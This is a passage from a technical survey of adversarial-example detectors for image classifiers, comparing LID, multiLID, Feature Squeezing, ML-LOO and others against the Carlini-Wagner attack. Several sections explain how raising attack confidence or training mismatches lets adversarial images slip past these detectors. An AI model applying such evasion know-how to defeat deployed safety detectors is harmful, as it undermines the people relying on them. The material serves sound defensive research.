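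Vashagh and Razavi-Far report the most complete settings, although their experimental protocol does not mention κ. Their attack allows any change up to an L2 distance of 3.0. That is about nine times the average distance of 0.33 that Opt needed to reach a random target on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier in Carlini and Wagner's original tests.

This limit makes the attack harder to compare with the others in the paper. On CIFAR-10, the AUC was 79.1% under PGD and 64.5% under the Carlini-Wagner-style attack, and the share of adversarial images caught at a 1% false positive rate fell from 21.5% to 1.4%. PGD had an L∞ limit of 8/255, which allows an L2 distance of at most 1.7 on a CIFAR-10 image. The Carlini-Wagner-style attack could therefore change the image almost twice as much. The verifier had also trained on PGD but not on this attack.

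On STL-10, a collection of larger photographs, the order was reversed, with an AUC of 79.9% under PGD and 87.9% under the Carlini-Wagner-style attack. At their full size of 96 by 96 pixels, these images have nine times as many values, so an L∞ limit of 8/255 allows an L2 distance of up to 5.2, which gave PGD the larger allowance. Both datasets' results fit the idea that the size of the permitted change mattered at least as much as the method of attack.

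Papers would be much easier to compare if they also reported the attack's success rate on the undefended classifier and the mean distortion of the adversarial images. Opt, when run well on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, almost always succeeds, with a mean L2 distortion of roughly 0.15 to 0.35 for the easiest target or a random one. Much larger distortions or frequent failures would reveal a poor implementation or an unusual setting, even if the paper left out κ and the number of iterations.

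### What the scores hide

A detector's high accuracy against Opt can depend on training with Opt. *FeatureLens* tried three small classifiers on the same image statistics: a support vector machine (SVM), a neural network and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. It trained each on either Carlini-Wagner or PGD images, then tested it on Carlini-Wagner images.

| Classifier | Accuracy after training on C&W | Accuracy after training on PGD | AUC after training on PGD |
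|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 98.40% | 98.00% | 98.68% |
| Neural network | 99.50% | 95.75% | 99.36% |
| XGBoost | 99.70% | 91.60% | 99.80% |

XGBoost was the best of the three when the training and test attacks matched, but the worst when they did not. Its AUC stayed at 99.80%, so its scores still ranked nearly all adversarial images above the normal ones, but the threshold it had learned from PGD was wrong for Carlini-Wagner images. On a balanced test set, an accuracy of 91.60% means the false positive rate and the share of missed attacks add up to 16.8%, compared with 0.6% at an accuracy of 99.70%. A different threshold could correct this, but a defender who has never seen the attack has no examples of it to set the threshold with.

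*AdvScan* trains only on normal power use, not on attacks. Out of 318,400 test cases, it missed 40 attacks and raised no false alarms. These figures combine FGSM, PGD and three norms of Carlini-Wagner, so they do not give a separate detection rate for the L2 attack, but that rate must be high. With 40 misses, the reported 99.984% detection rate implies about 250,000 adversarial inputs. If each of the five attack types supplied a fifth of them, the detector missed fewer than one L2 image in 1,000, even if all 40 misses came from the L2 attack. It is unclear how closely those images resemble the output of a standard Opt run.

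*Provable Adversarial Detection* compares its 97.0% accuracy against Carlini-Wagner with 86.0% for Feature Squeezing, an older method that checks whether smoothing the image changes the prediction. The comparison used a threshold for Feature Squeezing that flags 20% of clean training images. If half the test images are clean and the rate stays at 20%, Feature Squeezing cannot score above 90%, even if it catches every attack. Its 86.0% would then mean it caught 92% of the Carlini-Wagner images. A threshold that flagged fewer clean images would also have missed more attacks.

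The choice of threshold can greatly affect how many adversarial images a detector catches. Wan and Yang set Feature Squeezing to flag about 0.1% of normal images, and it caught only 21% to 37% of adversarial ones, depending on the attack. They used a different classifier and different attacks, so the threshold does not account for the whole gap. Still, a method that performs respectably when it flags one in five normal images may be of little use when false alarms have to be rare.

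The theory in *Provable Adversarial Detection* is also weakest for the kind of image that Opt produces. It guarantees a gap between clean and adversarial images equal to a term that grows with the square of the largest pixel change, minus a term that depends on the clean images, so the guaranteed gap is zero if the change is small enough. The 97.0% result is therefore experimental, and the proof does not guarantee that the detector will catch the attack's smallest changes.

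### Adaptive tests in the same papers

Two of the five papers include attacks that optimise against the detector. Vashagh and Razavi-Far do this for every attack in their main comparison, so their Carlini-Wagner row is not an oblivious result and is not comparable with the 97% or 99% in other papers. They also wrote *GraphRectify*, on moving a detector from one classifier to another, and tested that method with four detector-aware attacks. *Provable Adversarial Detection* reports 84% to 90% detection against an attacker who knows the method but not the secret key. That attacker uses PGD, so the paper has no adaptive version of its Carlini-Wagner result.

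The adaptive test in *AdvScan* is more limited. The attacker gradually weakens the attack until the detector stops flagging the image, then checks whether the label is still wrong. In 500 runs for each attack, the label was never wrong by that point. But the attacker does not include the detector's score in the objective, so it never searches for a different change of the same size that would look normal to the detector. The test is closer to an oblivious test repeated at many attack strengths.

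### Leaving the attack out

Wan and Yang tested for false positives more strictly than the 2017 survey advised. They set every detector's threshold on 50,000 normal images, aiming for a false positive rate of 0.1%, and measured false positives on another 100,000. Their own detector flagged 27 of these and caught at least 99.48% of the images from each attack. All the attacks targeted only the classifier, with an L∞ limit of 3/255.

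Their results show that the attack's loss function can greatly affect detection, even in an oblivious test. They ran APGD once with cross-entropy and once with DLR, the scaled difference of logits proposed by Croce and Hein. The table gives the share of successful attacks that four detectors caught. Defend-CLIP uses the shift in an image's features under noise, CSR uses their change after frequency filtering, and TTP uses the effect of padding the image.

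| Detector | APGD with cross-entropy | APGD with DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend-CLIP | 0.10% | 53.91% | 0.26% |
| CSR | 98.79% | 18.55% | 98.99% |
| TTP | 99.77% | 59.08% | 99.64% |
| Wan and Yang | 100.00% | 99.48% | 100.00% |

CSR looks almost perfect against cross-entropy but misses four in five of the DLR images. Defend-CLIP has the opposite problem. The AutoAttack results show neither difference, although AutoAttack is a suite of four attacks. It runs the cross-entropy version of APGD first, then runs the others only on images that the classifier still gets right. Few such images remain when the classifier is undefended, so the AutoAttack column is nearly the same as the cross-entropy column. AutoAttack works well for measuring a classifier's robustness, but it may test a detector much more narrowly than its four attacks suggest.

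Opt's loss is a difference of logits, so it is closer to DLR than to cross-entropy. Opt also changes images much less than an L∞ limit of 3/255 allows. That limit permits an L2 distance of up to 4.6 on the 224-by-224 photographs that Wan and Yang used, whereas Carlini and Wagner's attack needed only 0.32 on average for a different ImageNet classifier. High detection rates at 3/255 therefore don't show how well the same detectors would handle such small changes.

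## The local intrinsic dimensionality study

Ma and colleagues tested a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) on Opt and four other attacks. It detected Opt images better than two earlier scores did on all three datasets they tried. They called Opt the most effective attack, but on CIFAR-10 it was one of the easiest for the LID detector to detect, and far easier than FGM, the simplest attack in the comparison.

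### Estimating dimension from distances

The idea behind LID is that volume grows faster with radius in spaces of higher dimension. Doubling the radius multiplies the length of an interval by 2, the area of a disc by 4 and the volume of a ball by 8. In m dimensions, volume grows as rᵐ, so two balls around the same point reveal the dimension:

m = ln(V₂/V₁) / ln(r₂/r₁)

With data, we count the points inside each ball instead of measuring its volume. If 10 images lie within a distance of 1 and 40 lie within a distance of 2, the dimension is ln 4 / ln 2 = 2. The dimension can be this low even if each image has 3,072 pixel values, because the images may all lie near a curved surface in that much larger space.

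For the formal definition, let F(r) be the probability that a random data point lies within distance r of x. Then

LID(r) = r·F′(r) / F(r)

and the LID of x is the limit of this ratio as r shrinks to zero. If F(r) = a·rᵐ for some constant a, the ratio is exactly m. Real data rarely give a whole number.

Nobody knows F for real images, so Ma and colleagues estimate LID from the distances r₁ to r_k between x and its k nearest neighbours, in increasing order:

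LID(x) ≈ −((1/k) Σᵢ log(rᵢ/r_k))⁻¹

The table works this out for two sets of four distances, using natural logarithms.

| Distances | Ratios to the largest | Sum of the logarithms | Estimated LID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.75, 1 | −2.37 | 1.7 |
| 3.4, 3.6, 3.8, 4 | 0.85, 0.90, 0.95, 1 | −0.32 | 12.5 |

The furthest neighbour is at distance 4 in both rows, but in the lower row the other neighbours are almost as far away. This is typical of high dimensions, where most of a ball's volume lies near its surface. Halving the radius leaves a quarter of a disc's area but only about a thousandth of a ten-dimensional ball's volume.

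The LID estimate depends only on the ratios between distances, so multiplying every distance by 10 leaves it unchanged. This distinguishes LID from measures of density. Ma and colleagues illustrate the difference with a normal point and an adversarial one that have the same number of neighbours (50), the same mean distance to them (0.19) and the same kernel density (0.92). The estimated LID is 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

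The estimate is noisy when k is small. *Unfolding Local Growth Rate Estimates for (Almost) Perfect Adversarial Detection* (Lorenz, Keuper and Keuper, 2022) points out that the estimate's variance grows with the square of the LID. With 20 neighbours, the standard deviation is about 22% of the true value.

### Why adversarial examples should score higher

Ma and colleagues assume that normal images lie close to a surface of fairly low dimension. An attack can change every pixel, so it will probably push the image off that surface into the surrounding space, which has many more dimensions. They also expect an adversarial image to have neighbours from more than one such surface, because an image whose neighbours all came from its original class would probably still get the right label. Together, those neighbours span more dimensions than any one surface.

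Moving a point off a surface can raise its LID estimate. Suppose a point on a flat surface has neighbours on that surface at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, which gives an estimated LID of 1.7. Moving the point 3 units straight off the surface changes the distances to 3.2, 3.6, 4.2 and 5 and raises the estimate to 4.2. Moving it only 0.5 units raises the estimate to just 1.8.

The Opt attack changes a CIFAR-10 image by much less than the usual distance between two photographs, so LID should reveal little in the pixels. It is more likely to reveal the attack in the later layers, because the attack has to change the network's output a lot. Ma and colleagues found that LID in their CIFAR-10 network began to separate Opt images from the others only in the fully connected layers near the end, and separated them clearly at the final softmax layer.

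They describe their explanation as an initial intuition. How each layer of a network alters LID remains an open question in their paper.

### How they ran the test

Ma and colleagues trained one classifier for each dataset, with accuracies of 99.29% on MNIST, 84.56% on CIFAR-10 and 92.18% on SVHN. They discarded the test images that the classifier got wrong, then used 80% of the rest to train the detectors and 20% to test them.

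They then made an adversarial version and a noisy version of each remaining image, with noise about as large as the adversarial change. A classifier should tolerate random noise, so the detector had to treat the noisy images as harmless. This left two harmless images, the original and the noisy one, for every adversarial image.

For each version of an image, they measured the L2 distances between its activations at every layer and those of 100 normal images. They used the distances to the nearest 20 (30 for SVHN) to estimate the LID at each layer. The CIFAR-10 network has 26 layers by their count, including the input and the softmax output, so each image had 26 estimates. A logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of these estimates, turned them into a detection score.

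For comparison, Ma and colleagues trained logistic regression detectors on the two scores of Feinman and colleagues, using each score separately and both together. The scores are kernel density (KD) and uncertainty under dropout, which Ma and colleagues call Bayesian uncertainty (BU).

*Code for paper "Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality"* (Ma, 2018) gives further details, although it was later updated and may differ from the code that produced the published results. It runs Opt with κ = 0, a random target class, and nine values of c, with up to 1,000 iterations for each value. It uses one noise level for each dataset and attack. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation per pixel value is 0.0504 for FGM and 0.007 for Opt, which corresponds to L2 distances of about 2.8 and 0.39. The noise therefore matches the average size of the attack's changes, but not the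 size of the change to each image.

The Opt run on CIFAR-10 looks sound. The mean distortion was 0.37, close to the 0.33 that Carlini and Wagner reported for random targets, and the classifier labelled only 0.01% of the images correctly. The MNIST run looks weaker. Its mean distortion was 4.21, compared with Carlini and Wagner's 3.47, and the classifier still labelled 3.92% of the images correctly.

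The choice of reference images may also have helped the detector. The 100 normal images include the original of each adversarial image, which a real defender would not have. The code skips the closest of the 100, which is the image itself for a normal image and usually the original for a noisy one. But if a deep layer has moved an adversarial image far from its original, the code skips a genuine neighbour. With k = 20 and evenly spread data, that alone raises the estimate by about 13%. Part of the gap in LID could therefore come from the procedure, but its effect on the results is unknown.

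### Results on the Opt attack

LID had the highest AUC on Opt for every dataset:

| Dataset | KD | BU | KD and BU | LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.15% | 71.30% | 95.35% | 99.24% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.35% | 91.39% | 93.77% | 98.94% |
| SVHN | 87.41% | 87.13% | 90.66% | 97.60% |

Because these figures are close to the maximum, a small increase means a large reduction in ranking errors. On CIFAR-10, the combined KD and BU detector ranked a random adversarial image below a random harmless one 6.2% of the time, compared with 1.1% for LID. The paper does not give the share of attacks caught at a low false positive rate, so the practical benefit is harder to judge.

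*On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) repeated the test with κ = 0 and got an AUC of 99.05% on CIFAR-10, nearly the same as the original result. On MNIST it got only 89.19%, ten points below the original. The original CIFAR-10 result is therefore better supported than the MNIST one.

### Training on FGM and testing on Opt

On CIFAR-10, Ma and colleagues also trained the detectors on FGM images alone and tested them on the other attacks. The table lists LID's AUCs from this test next to its AUCs when trained and tested on the same attack, along with each attack's mean distortion.

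| Attack | Mean L2 distortion | KD and BU, same attack | LID, same attack | LID, trained on FGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGM | 2.74 | 70.40% | 82.38% | 82.38% |
| BIM-a | 0.48 | 81.33% | 82.51% | 82.30% |
| BIM-b | 3.39 | 98.90% | 99.78% | 91.61% |
| JSMA | 3.64 | 88.91% | 95.87% | 89.93% |
| Opt | 0.37 | 93.77% | 98.94% | 93.32% |

An LID detector trained on FGM, not Opt, still scored 93.32% on Opt. Ma and colleagues take this to suggest that different attacks lead to regions with similar dimensional properties. But LID's advantage over KD and BU shrank to about two percentage points. When trained on FGM, KD alone scored 91.22% on Opt and BU alone scored 91.27%, almost the same as when they were trained on Opt.

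KD and BU probably lost so little because each is a single number. Training does little more than set whether high or low values are suspicious and where the threshold lies, and AUC does not depend on the threshold. Getting the direction wrong can still lower the score sharply. BU scored 97.32% on BIM-b when it trained on BIM-b, but 2.65% when it trained on FGM. These figures add up to almost exactly 100%, as they would if the ranking had reversed. BIM-b pushes images so far past the boundary that dropout disturbs them less than it disturbs normal images. The LID detector has 26 weights, so it can fit its training attack more closely, and its score can fall further when the attack changes.

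Lorenz and colleagues got much worse results when they trained LID detectors on FGSM and tested them on the Carlini-Wagner attack. Across five combinations of dataset and network, the AUC with logistic regression was between 49.5% and 57.1%. Two combinations gave exactly 50.0% in every run, which suggests that the detector gave every image the same score, perhaps because of a scaling problem. With a random forest, which combines many decision trees, the AUC was 74.3% and 81.5% on two CIFAR-10 networks but no higher than 56% on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Ma and colleagues' 93.32% may therefore be specific to their network and setup.

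### Why Opt was easier to detect than FGM

Ma and colleagues call Opt "arguably the most effective to date", but on CIFAR-10 LID detected it better (98.94%) than FGM (82.38%) or BIM-a (82.51%). On SVHN, however, LID scored almost the same on Opt (97.60%) and FGM (97.61%), and on MNIST its lowest score was on JSMA.

Even when trained on FGM, the LID detector scored higher on Opt than on FGM, so it did not do better on Opt just because it had trained on Opt. KD and BU also did much better on Opt than on FGM, so the pattern is not peculiar to LID.

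The noisy images may explain part of the gap. The noise in the FGM test was about seven times as large as in the Opt test, which probably made the harmless images harder to tell from the adversarial ones. Nobody has tested this by changing only the noise. The size of the noise also can't explain BIM-a's poor score, because the noise in that test was nearly as small as in the Opt test.

Another conjecture is that LID detects the near-tie at which Opt stops when κ = 0. Suppose the 100 reference images include ten from each class, and the network is almost certain about all of them. At the softmax layer, an image with two classes tied at 50% is about 0.71 away from every reference image in those two classes and 1.22 away from the others. Its 20 nearest neighbours are therefore all about equally far away, so its LID is very high. A normal image is at almost zero distance from about nine neighbours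 and 1.41 away from the rest, so its LID is low.

This would explain why the separation was clearest at the softmax layer. BIM-a is a difficulty for this explanation because it also stops as soon as the label changes. But each step in Ma's code moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.28, and the mean distortion was 0.48, so BIM-a typically took only one or two steps and may have gone well past the boundary. On MNIST, where it needed at least eight steps on average and could stop closer to the boundary, LID scored 99.60%. These results fit the explanation, but it is inferred from the attack settings and not tested by experiment.

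Tests with a higher κ check the near-tie explanation more directly, but their results disagree. On CIFAR-10, *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* found that the AUC fell to 82.87% at κ = 40, as that explanation predicts. Ma and colleagues got an AUC of 98.45% at κ = 40 on networks with batch normalisation, which rescales activations inside the network. A near-tie therefore cannot be the only signal in those networks.

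Unlike FGM and BIM, Opt also used a random target class, which may lead to more unusual images than the easiest wrong class does. This seems unlikely to be the main reason, because in the same batch-normalisation experiment LID scored 98.75% on Opt with κ = 0, 88.55% on FGM, and 98.78% on DeepFool, which is untargeted and stops near the boundary.

Lorenz and colleagues found the opposite order with their version of the original LID detector:

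| Dataset and network | LID on FGSM | LID on Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | 99.5% | 91.2% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 90.1% | 85.2% |
| CIFAR-100, wide residual network | 100.0% | 56.3% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 83.6% | 66.0% |
| ImageNet, wide residual network | 89.1% | 62.0% |

They used no noisy images, which should make FGSM's larger change easier to detect. They also measured LID only at hidden activation layers, so their detector could not use a near-tie in the softmax output. Both differences fit the explanations above, but the networks also differed, and no experiment has separated these causes. The scores were also unstable. The 91.2% on CIFAR-10 is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of about 8 points, and another comparison in the same paper gives 98.81% for what appears to be the same setup.

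Testing a detector on Opt doesn't replace testing it on weaker attacks. If Ma and colleagues had tested LID only on Opt, it would have looked nearly perfect on CIFAR-10, and they would have missed its much lower scores on FGM and BIM-a.

### The limits that Ma and colleagues stated

Ma and colleagues proposed LID mainly to characterise the regions where adversarial examples lie. They called the detector a proof of concept and wrote that a pure defence would need stronger assumptions about the attacker. They used the attacks' default settings and warned that careful tuning might produce stronger adversarial examples. They left detection across different levels of attack confidence to future work.

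Small minibatches were another limitation. Comparing each image with 1,000 normal images instead of 100 improved the best AUC but required more computation.

The study's own adaptive attack failed to beat the detector, but *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports that high-confidence images made with the Opt attack are enough to fool it.

### Later detectors that use intrinsic dimension

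Lorenz and colleagues proposed a successor called multiLID. The original estimator averages the logarithms of the distance ratios, which discards information. For example, distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an LID of 1.7, and so do 1.82, 1.82, 1.82 and 4. MultiLID keeps each logarithm as a separate feature, so 20 neighbours at each of 13 layers give 260 numbers per image, which a random forest uses to classify the image.

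MultiLID scored an AUC of 100% on the Carlini-Wagner attack for all five combinations in the table above, including CIFAR-100, where LID had scored close to chance. Most of the improvement came from separating the features, since multiLID with logistic regression scored at least 99.9%. But the study trained and tested each detector on the same attack with fixed settings, and the test sets contained only a few hundred images. Lorenz and colleagues write that they "do not claim to have solved the actual problem".

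In *GradID*, Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki (2025) estimate the dimension of gradients instead of activations. For each image, they compute how the classifier's loss changes with the weights of its last layer. They add this gradient to a set of gradients from normal images and flag the image if the set's estimated dimension becomes unusually high or low. Against the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 2, they report detecting 100% of adversarial images on CIFAR-10 and 87.6% on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

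These rates are hard to compare with the LID results. The thresholds are the 10th and 90th percentiles for clean images, so the detector should flag about one clean image in five. The loss also depends on the image's true label, which a defender would not know. An adversarial image has a high loss because the classifier misclassifies it, so the detector may partly be recognising errors and could also flag ordinary mistakes.

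*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the original LID study, also tests LID on models that combine images and text, and compares it with three other geometric scores. On ImageNet photographs, with an attack on the image encoder of a model called ALBEF, LID scored 91.85%, while Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image lies from the centre of the clean data after allowing for their spread, scored 99.94%. With a version of CLIP, LID scored 99.31% and the plain average distance to the nearest neighbours scored 99.65%. The CLIP result is surprising because the 2018 paper had used average neighbour distance as an example of a measure that can miss adversarial images. The main tests use L∞ attacks with a limit of 8/255, so they don't show how LID would do against Opt on these models.

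Other researchers now apply LID outside image recognition. *Geometry-Guided Adversarial Prompt Detection via Curvature and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) uses it to look for adversarial prompts. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) measures it layer by layer in the speech models WavLM and wav2vec 2.0, and compares adversarial changes with harmless ones at the same signal-to-noise ratio. Ma and colleagues made a similar comparison with their noisy images.

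## Tests that change the attack's confidence or let it account for the detector

The LID detector's AUC of 98.94% on CIFAR-10 comes from a test in which κ was 0 and the attack did not account for the detector. A tester can make that test harder by raising κ, which makes the classifier more certain of the wrong label, or by including the detector in the attack's objective. Raising κ alone leaves the attack oblivious, because it still uses no knowledge of the detector.

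### Raising κ against the LID detector

In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Lu, Chen and Yu tested the LID detector at five values of κ. They used the classifiers that Ma and colleagues had released and attacked 1,000 correctly classified images from each dataset, counting any wrong label as a success. For each κ, they trained a new detector on images made with that κ. This favours the detector, since a real defender would not know the attacker's κ.

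| κ | CIFAR-10, AUC | CIFAR-10, attacks caught | MNIST, AUC | MNIST, attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.05% | 89.17% | 89.19% | 58.56% |
| 10 | 93.87% | 65.35% | 85.99% | 53.83% |
| 20 | 83.24% | 43.18% | 78.61% | 36.79% |
| 30 | 82.87% | 43.31% | 77.75% | 31.45% |
| 40 | 82.87% | 40.38% | 81.94% | 48.89% |

On CIFAR-10, the AUC fell by almost 16 points between κ = 0 and κ = 20 and then barely changed. The share of attacks caught fell by more than half. On MNIST, the detector's score started lower and partly recovered at κ = 40. The paper gives no false positive rates for the detection figures, so the AUC is the safer basis for comparison.

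When κ = 0, the top two classes nearly tie at the softmax layer, which probably raises an image's LID. Losing this near-tie at higher κ may explain some of the drop in AUC. At κ = 10, the winning class already has a probability above 99.9%, so that signal should be gone, but the AUC on CIFAR-10 was still 93.87%. The detector must also have been using other differences, perhaps in earlier layers, and these had largely faded by κ = 20.

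The effect also depends on the network, since the AUC in Ma and colleagues' own tests was still 98.45% at κ = 40 on networks with batch normalisation.

Lu, Chen and Yu also tested the elastic-net attack (EAD), which extends Opt by penalising the sum of the absolute pixel changes as well as the squared L2 distance. On CIFAR-10 with κ = 0, the detector's AUC was 82.22% or 93.85%, depending on which distance they used to pick the best image from each run. Both are well below the 99.05% for Opt. EAD uses the same logit-margin loss, so the classifier should also be close to a tie between two classes on its images. The near-tie therefore cannot be the only reason Opt images are easy to detect, unless EAD's optimiser overshoots the boundary.

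### A detector trained on the default attack

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner obtained the LID detector that Ma and colleagues had trained on the L2 Opt attack, and trained another on FGSM images. They then made high-confidence adversarial examples for the classifier without accounting for either detector.

These images cut the classifier's accuracy to 2%, although no pixel value changed by more than 0.015, or about four of the 255 brightness levels. LID passed 97% of them as benign, nearly the same share as for unmodified test images (98%).

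κ was not the only thing that changed, because the attack minimised L∞ distortion instead of L2. On a CIFAR-10 image, an L∞ limit of 0.015 allows an L2 distance of up to 0.83, more than twice the mean of 0.37 in Ma and colleagues' Opt test. The experiment is strong evidence that a good score on the default attack need not carry over to other attacks, but it can't isolate the effect of confidence. Lu, Chen and Yu's table is better for that purpose, since they kept the L2 norm throughout. Their detector still caught about 40% of attacks at κ = 40. The gap between 40% and 3% could come from the norm, from the detector's training or from the threshold.

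The paper's summary table instead lists 5% accuracy for LID with a limit of 0.031. A larger limit should let the attack do at least as well, so the two figures probably come from different runs, but LID fails almost completely in both.

### Training on several confidence levels

Training the detector on images with a range of κ values made it much worse at catching the default attack (κ = 0) and did not help at higher values. Lu, Chen and Yu trained on κ = 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 together, which gave the detector five times as many adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, the AUC at κ = 0 dropped from 99.05% to 84.18%, and the share of attacks caught dropped from 89% to 45%. At κ = 20 and above, the AUC fell by up to one point.

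They found this surprising, but a simple example shows how it can happen. Suppose natural images have a score of about 5, images with κ = 0 have a score of 9, and images with κ = 40 have a score of 2. One threshold can separate either adversarial group from the natural images, but not both at once. Logistic regression has a similar limitation with 26 scores, because it can draw only one flat boundary. A classifier that can draw a curved boundary might cope better with mixed training.

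In *ML-LOO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) ran a similar experiment on CIFAR-10 with a different network. They trained four detectors on Carlini-Wagner images with κ drawn at random from the odd numbers between 1 and 29, then tested them on images with κ = 0, with the same mixture of κ values, and with κ = 50. The table gives the AUCs, with each detector's result on the default attack for comparison.

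| Detector | Trained and tested on the default attack | Mixed training, κ = 0 | Mixed training, mixed κ | Mixed training, κ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KD and BU | 62.3% | 62.3% | 62.0% | 82.9% |
| LID | 99.0% | 44.5% | 64.9% | 81.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 96.2% | 64.1% | 64.0% | 96.6% |
| ML-LOO | 99.5% | 71.1% | 84.0% | 98.8% |

LID fell from almost perfect on the default attack to slightly worse than chance at κ = 0, even though the attack was the same and only the training images had changed. The example with a single threshold would also score below chance if images with κ = 0 lay on the opposite side of the natural images from those in the training set.

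All four detectors did best at κ = 50, so a higher κ did not make the attack harder to detect in this experiment. Yang and colleagues chose the range from 1 to 29 because it gave adversarial images about the same confidence levels as natural ones. The classifier is less confident on images made with κ = 0 than on natural images, and more confident on images made with κ = 50. Either difference can help a detector that has learned to recognize it, so the hardest images to detect may be those in between. The MNIST results of Lu, Chen and Yu fit this pattern, with detection worst at κ = 30 and better at κ = 40.

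Yang and colleagues' own detector, ML-LOO, blanks out one pixel at a time and records how much the predicted class's probability drops. These drops vary more from pixel to pixel in adversarial images. When the classifier is very confident, its final output reveals little, so ML-LOO also takes the same measurement on neurons in the middle layers, which can still show signs of uncertainty. ML-LOO was the best of the four detectors on mixed κ, but at a threshold that flagged 1% of natural images, it caught only 25% of the mixed-κ attacks, compared with 86% of the default attacks. At the same false positive rate, LID caught 1% of the mixed-κ attacks and 55% of the default ones.

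### Other detectors that depend on low confidence

The original tests of Feature Squeezing, which flags an image if simplifying it changes the classifier's output too much, used κ = 10. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, tested higher values of κ on 100 images from each dataset, with thresholds that flagged at most 5% of natural images. The table shows their results for the untargeted L2 attack, which did not account for the detector.

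| Dataset | κ | Attacks that succeeded despite the detector | Mean L2 distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0% | 1.96 |
| MNIST | 20 | 15% | 2.47 |
| MNIST | 30 | 64% | 3.02 |
| MNIST | 40 | 87% | 3.59 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32% | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 78% | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 96% | 1.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70 | 100% | 2.83 |

The detector looked perfect on MNIST at κ = 10 and nearly useless at κ = 40. The images also differed more from the originals as κ rose, and on CIFAR-10 the distance grew tenfold between κ = 10 and κ = 70. A distance of 2.83, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by about 13 of the 255 brightness levels. Sharma and Chen consider the distortion in their high-confidence images visually minimal, but acknowledge that it is more apparent in targeted attacks. Their result is most convincing in the middle of the κ range, where 78% of attacks on CIFAR-10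 succeeded at a distance of 0.71, or about three brightness levels per value.

Results also depend on the target class. When the target was the least likely class, only 6% of attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded at κ = 30, but 94% did at κ = 50. The same detector can therefore look strong or weak at the same κ, depending on how the tester chose the targets.

Some detectors rely on closeness to the boundary by design. *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack* (2020) runs the Carlini-Wagner attack on each incoming image and measures how far the image moves before its label changes. An image already attacked with κ = 0 lies next to the boundary, so the second attack hardly has to move it. The paper reports AUCs of up to 99.73% with default settings, and proves that detection becomes perfect in the limit under idealised conditions.

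The two-pixel network used earlier to explain the objective shows why the confidence κ could matter. The natural image (0.7, 0.5) is 0.141 from the boundary. With κ = 0, the attack ends at about (0.6, 0.6), almost on the boundary. With κ = 2, it ends at (0.4, 0.8), which is 0.283 from the boundary, twice as far as the natural image. A detector that flags short distances would catch the κ = 0 image but miss the κ = 2 image. The paper leaves tests of confidence to future work but predicts that traces of the first attack will still be noticeable.

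The same question arises for *GradID*, whose intrinsic-dimension test uses gradients. Razmjoo and colleagues base the test on the idea that an attack pushes an image just across the boundary, into a narrow region where the loss changes sharply. That description fits an image made with a small κ, such as κ = 2 in their Carlini-Wagner test, but it may not fit an image well inside the wrong class. Their result at κ = 2 doesn't show whether the test would detect such an image.

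### When high confidence gives an attack away

Very high logits can be a sign of an attack. In *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019) propose a detector that uses only the winning logit. For each class, they take the logits of correctly classified training images and find the quartiles, the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters. They set the threshold at the upper quartile plus several times the distance between the two quartiles.

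For example, if the quartiles for a class are 10 and 14 and the multiplier is 3, the threshold is 14 + 3 × 4 = 26. Any image with κ = 40 would then exceed the threshold unless the runner-up's logit were below −14, while an ordinary κ = 0 image would pass.

With a multiplier of 3, the rule wrongly flagged at most 0.07% of genuine images on the five networks tested. Each network also had a multiplier at which the rule flagged no genuine images. The rule takes almost no extra computation, because the classifier has already computed the logits.

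The rule's coverage is harder to judge, because it is measured as a share of the range of logits from zero to the highest value the attacks reached, not as a share of adversarial images. Ozbulak and colleagues report that the rule covers 26% of this range on MNIST, 68% on CIFAR-10 and between 75% and 89% on ImageNet. If the threshold is 26 and the highest logit is 104, the coverage is 75%, but the rule catches no attack whose logits stay below 26. They recommend the rule as a first check that takes little computation, and acknowledge that an attacker who knew about it could easily evade it.

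*SafetyNet* (2017) reports a similar trade-off with a detector that examines activation patterns inside the network. Adversarial images that the classifier labeled with high confidence had more abnormal patterns and were easier to detect. Attacks aimed at both the classifier and the detector produced low-confidence images, so *SafetyNet* adds a rule that rejects such images. An attacker then has to find an image that the classifier labels with high confidence and that also has normal enough activation patterns to pass the detector. How much this helps depends on the detector. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner made high-confidence adversarial images that passed the LID detector almost as often as natural images did.

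### Images made on another network

In a transfer test, the tester makes adversarial images on one network and presents them to another. A higher κ usually helps these images fool the second network, whose decision boundaries lie in slightly different places. Changing κ therefore affects both the number of attacks that work and the number that the detector catches.

Lu, Chen and Yu made their adversarial images using networks from Carlini and Wagner's code and tested them on Ma and colleagues' classifiers. They had trained the LID detector on the target network, using the same attack and κ. The last column below is calculated from their figures for accuracy with and without the detector and does not appear in their paper.

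| Dataset | κ | Images that fooled the target | All images flagged | Share of fooling images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 1.1% | 25.9% | 44% |
| MNIST | 20 | 42.0% | 34.7% | 32% |
| MNIST | 40 | 94.8% | 36.3% | 35% |
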